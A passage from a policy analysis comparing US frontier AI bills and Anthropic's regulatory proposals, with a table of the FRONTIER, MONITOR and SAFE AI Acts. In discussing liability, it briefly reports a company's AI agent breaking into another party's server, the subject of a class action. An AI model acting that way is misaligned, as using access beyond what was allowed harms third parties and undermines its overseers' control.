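A month later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The company may have changed its mind after the criticism, though a lobbyist's draft is also normally more modest than an essay. Either way, legislators would do well to judge a company by the clauses it sends them.

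David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that charge is premature because there is no rule yet to capture. Waiting before using a stronger model would also hurt the leading companies first, because they have the stronger models. The October draft fits the charge better, although its main fault was leniency rather than the strictness usually behind such charges.

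### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
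|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system, with approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
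| Distinctive feature | The least prescriptive | Makes official what the administration already does informally | Liability when a model harms third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would score 2 out of 2 on thresholds, on checking and on the consequences of breaking the rules. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. That would cover the problem illustrated by FINRA's precedent, in which the harm comes from something just outside the regulator's remit. Under the Act's liability rules, a company whose agent broke into someone else's server could owe damages without any regulator having to act. Liability for this kind of harm is already being litigated in California, where OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

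Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill would need either the signature of Trump, who still opposes federal legislation, or enough votes to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in mid-2028.

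The Standards Authority could have been at work for more than a year by then. It plans to certify auditors, and the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on independent organisations to verify what companies do. A new regulator with few staff would be tempted to accept auditors the Standards Authority had already certified. That might be sensible if certification were hard to get, but developers would then have helped to choose their own auditors, which the law was meant to prevent.
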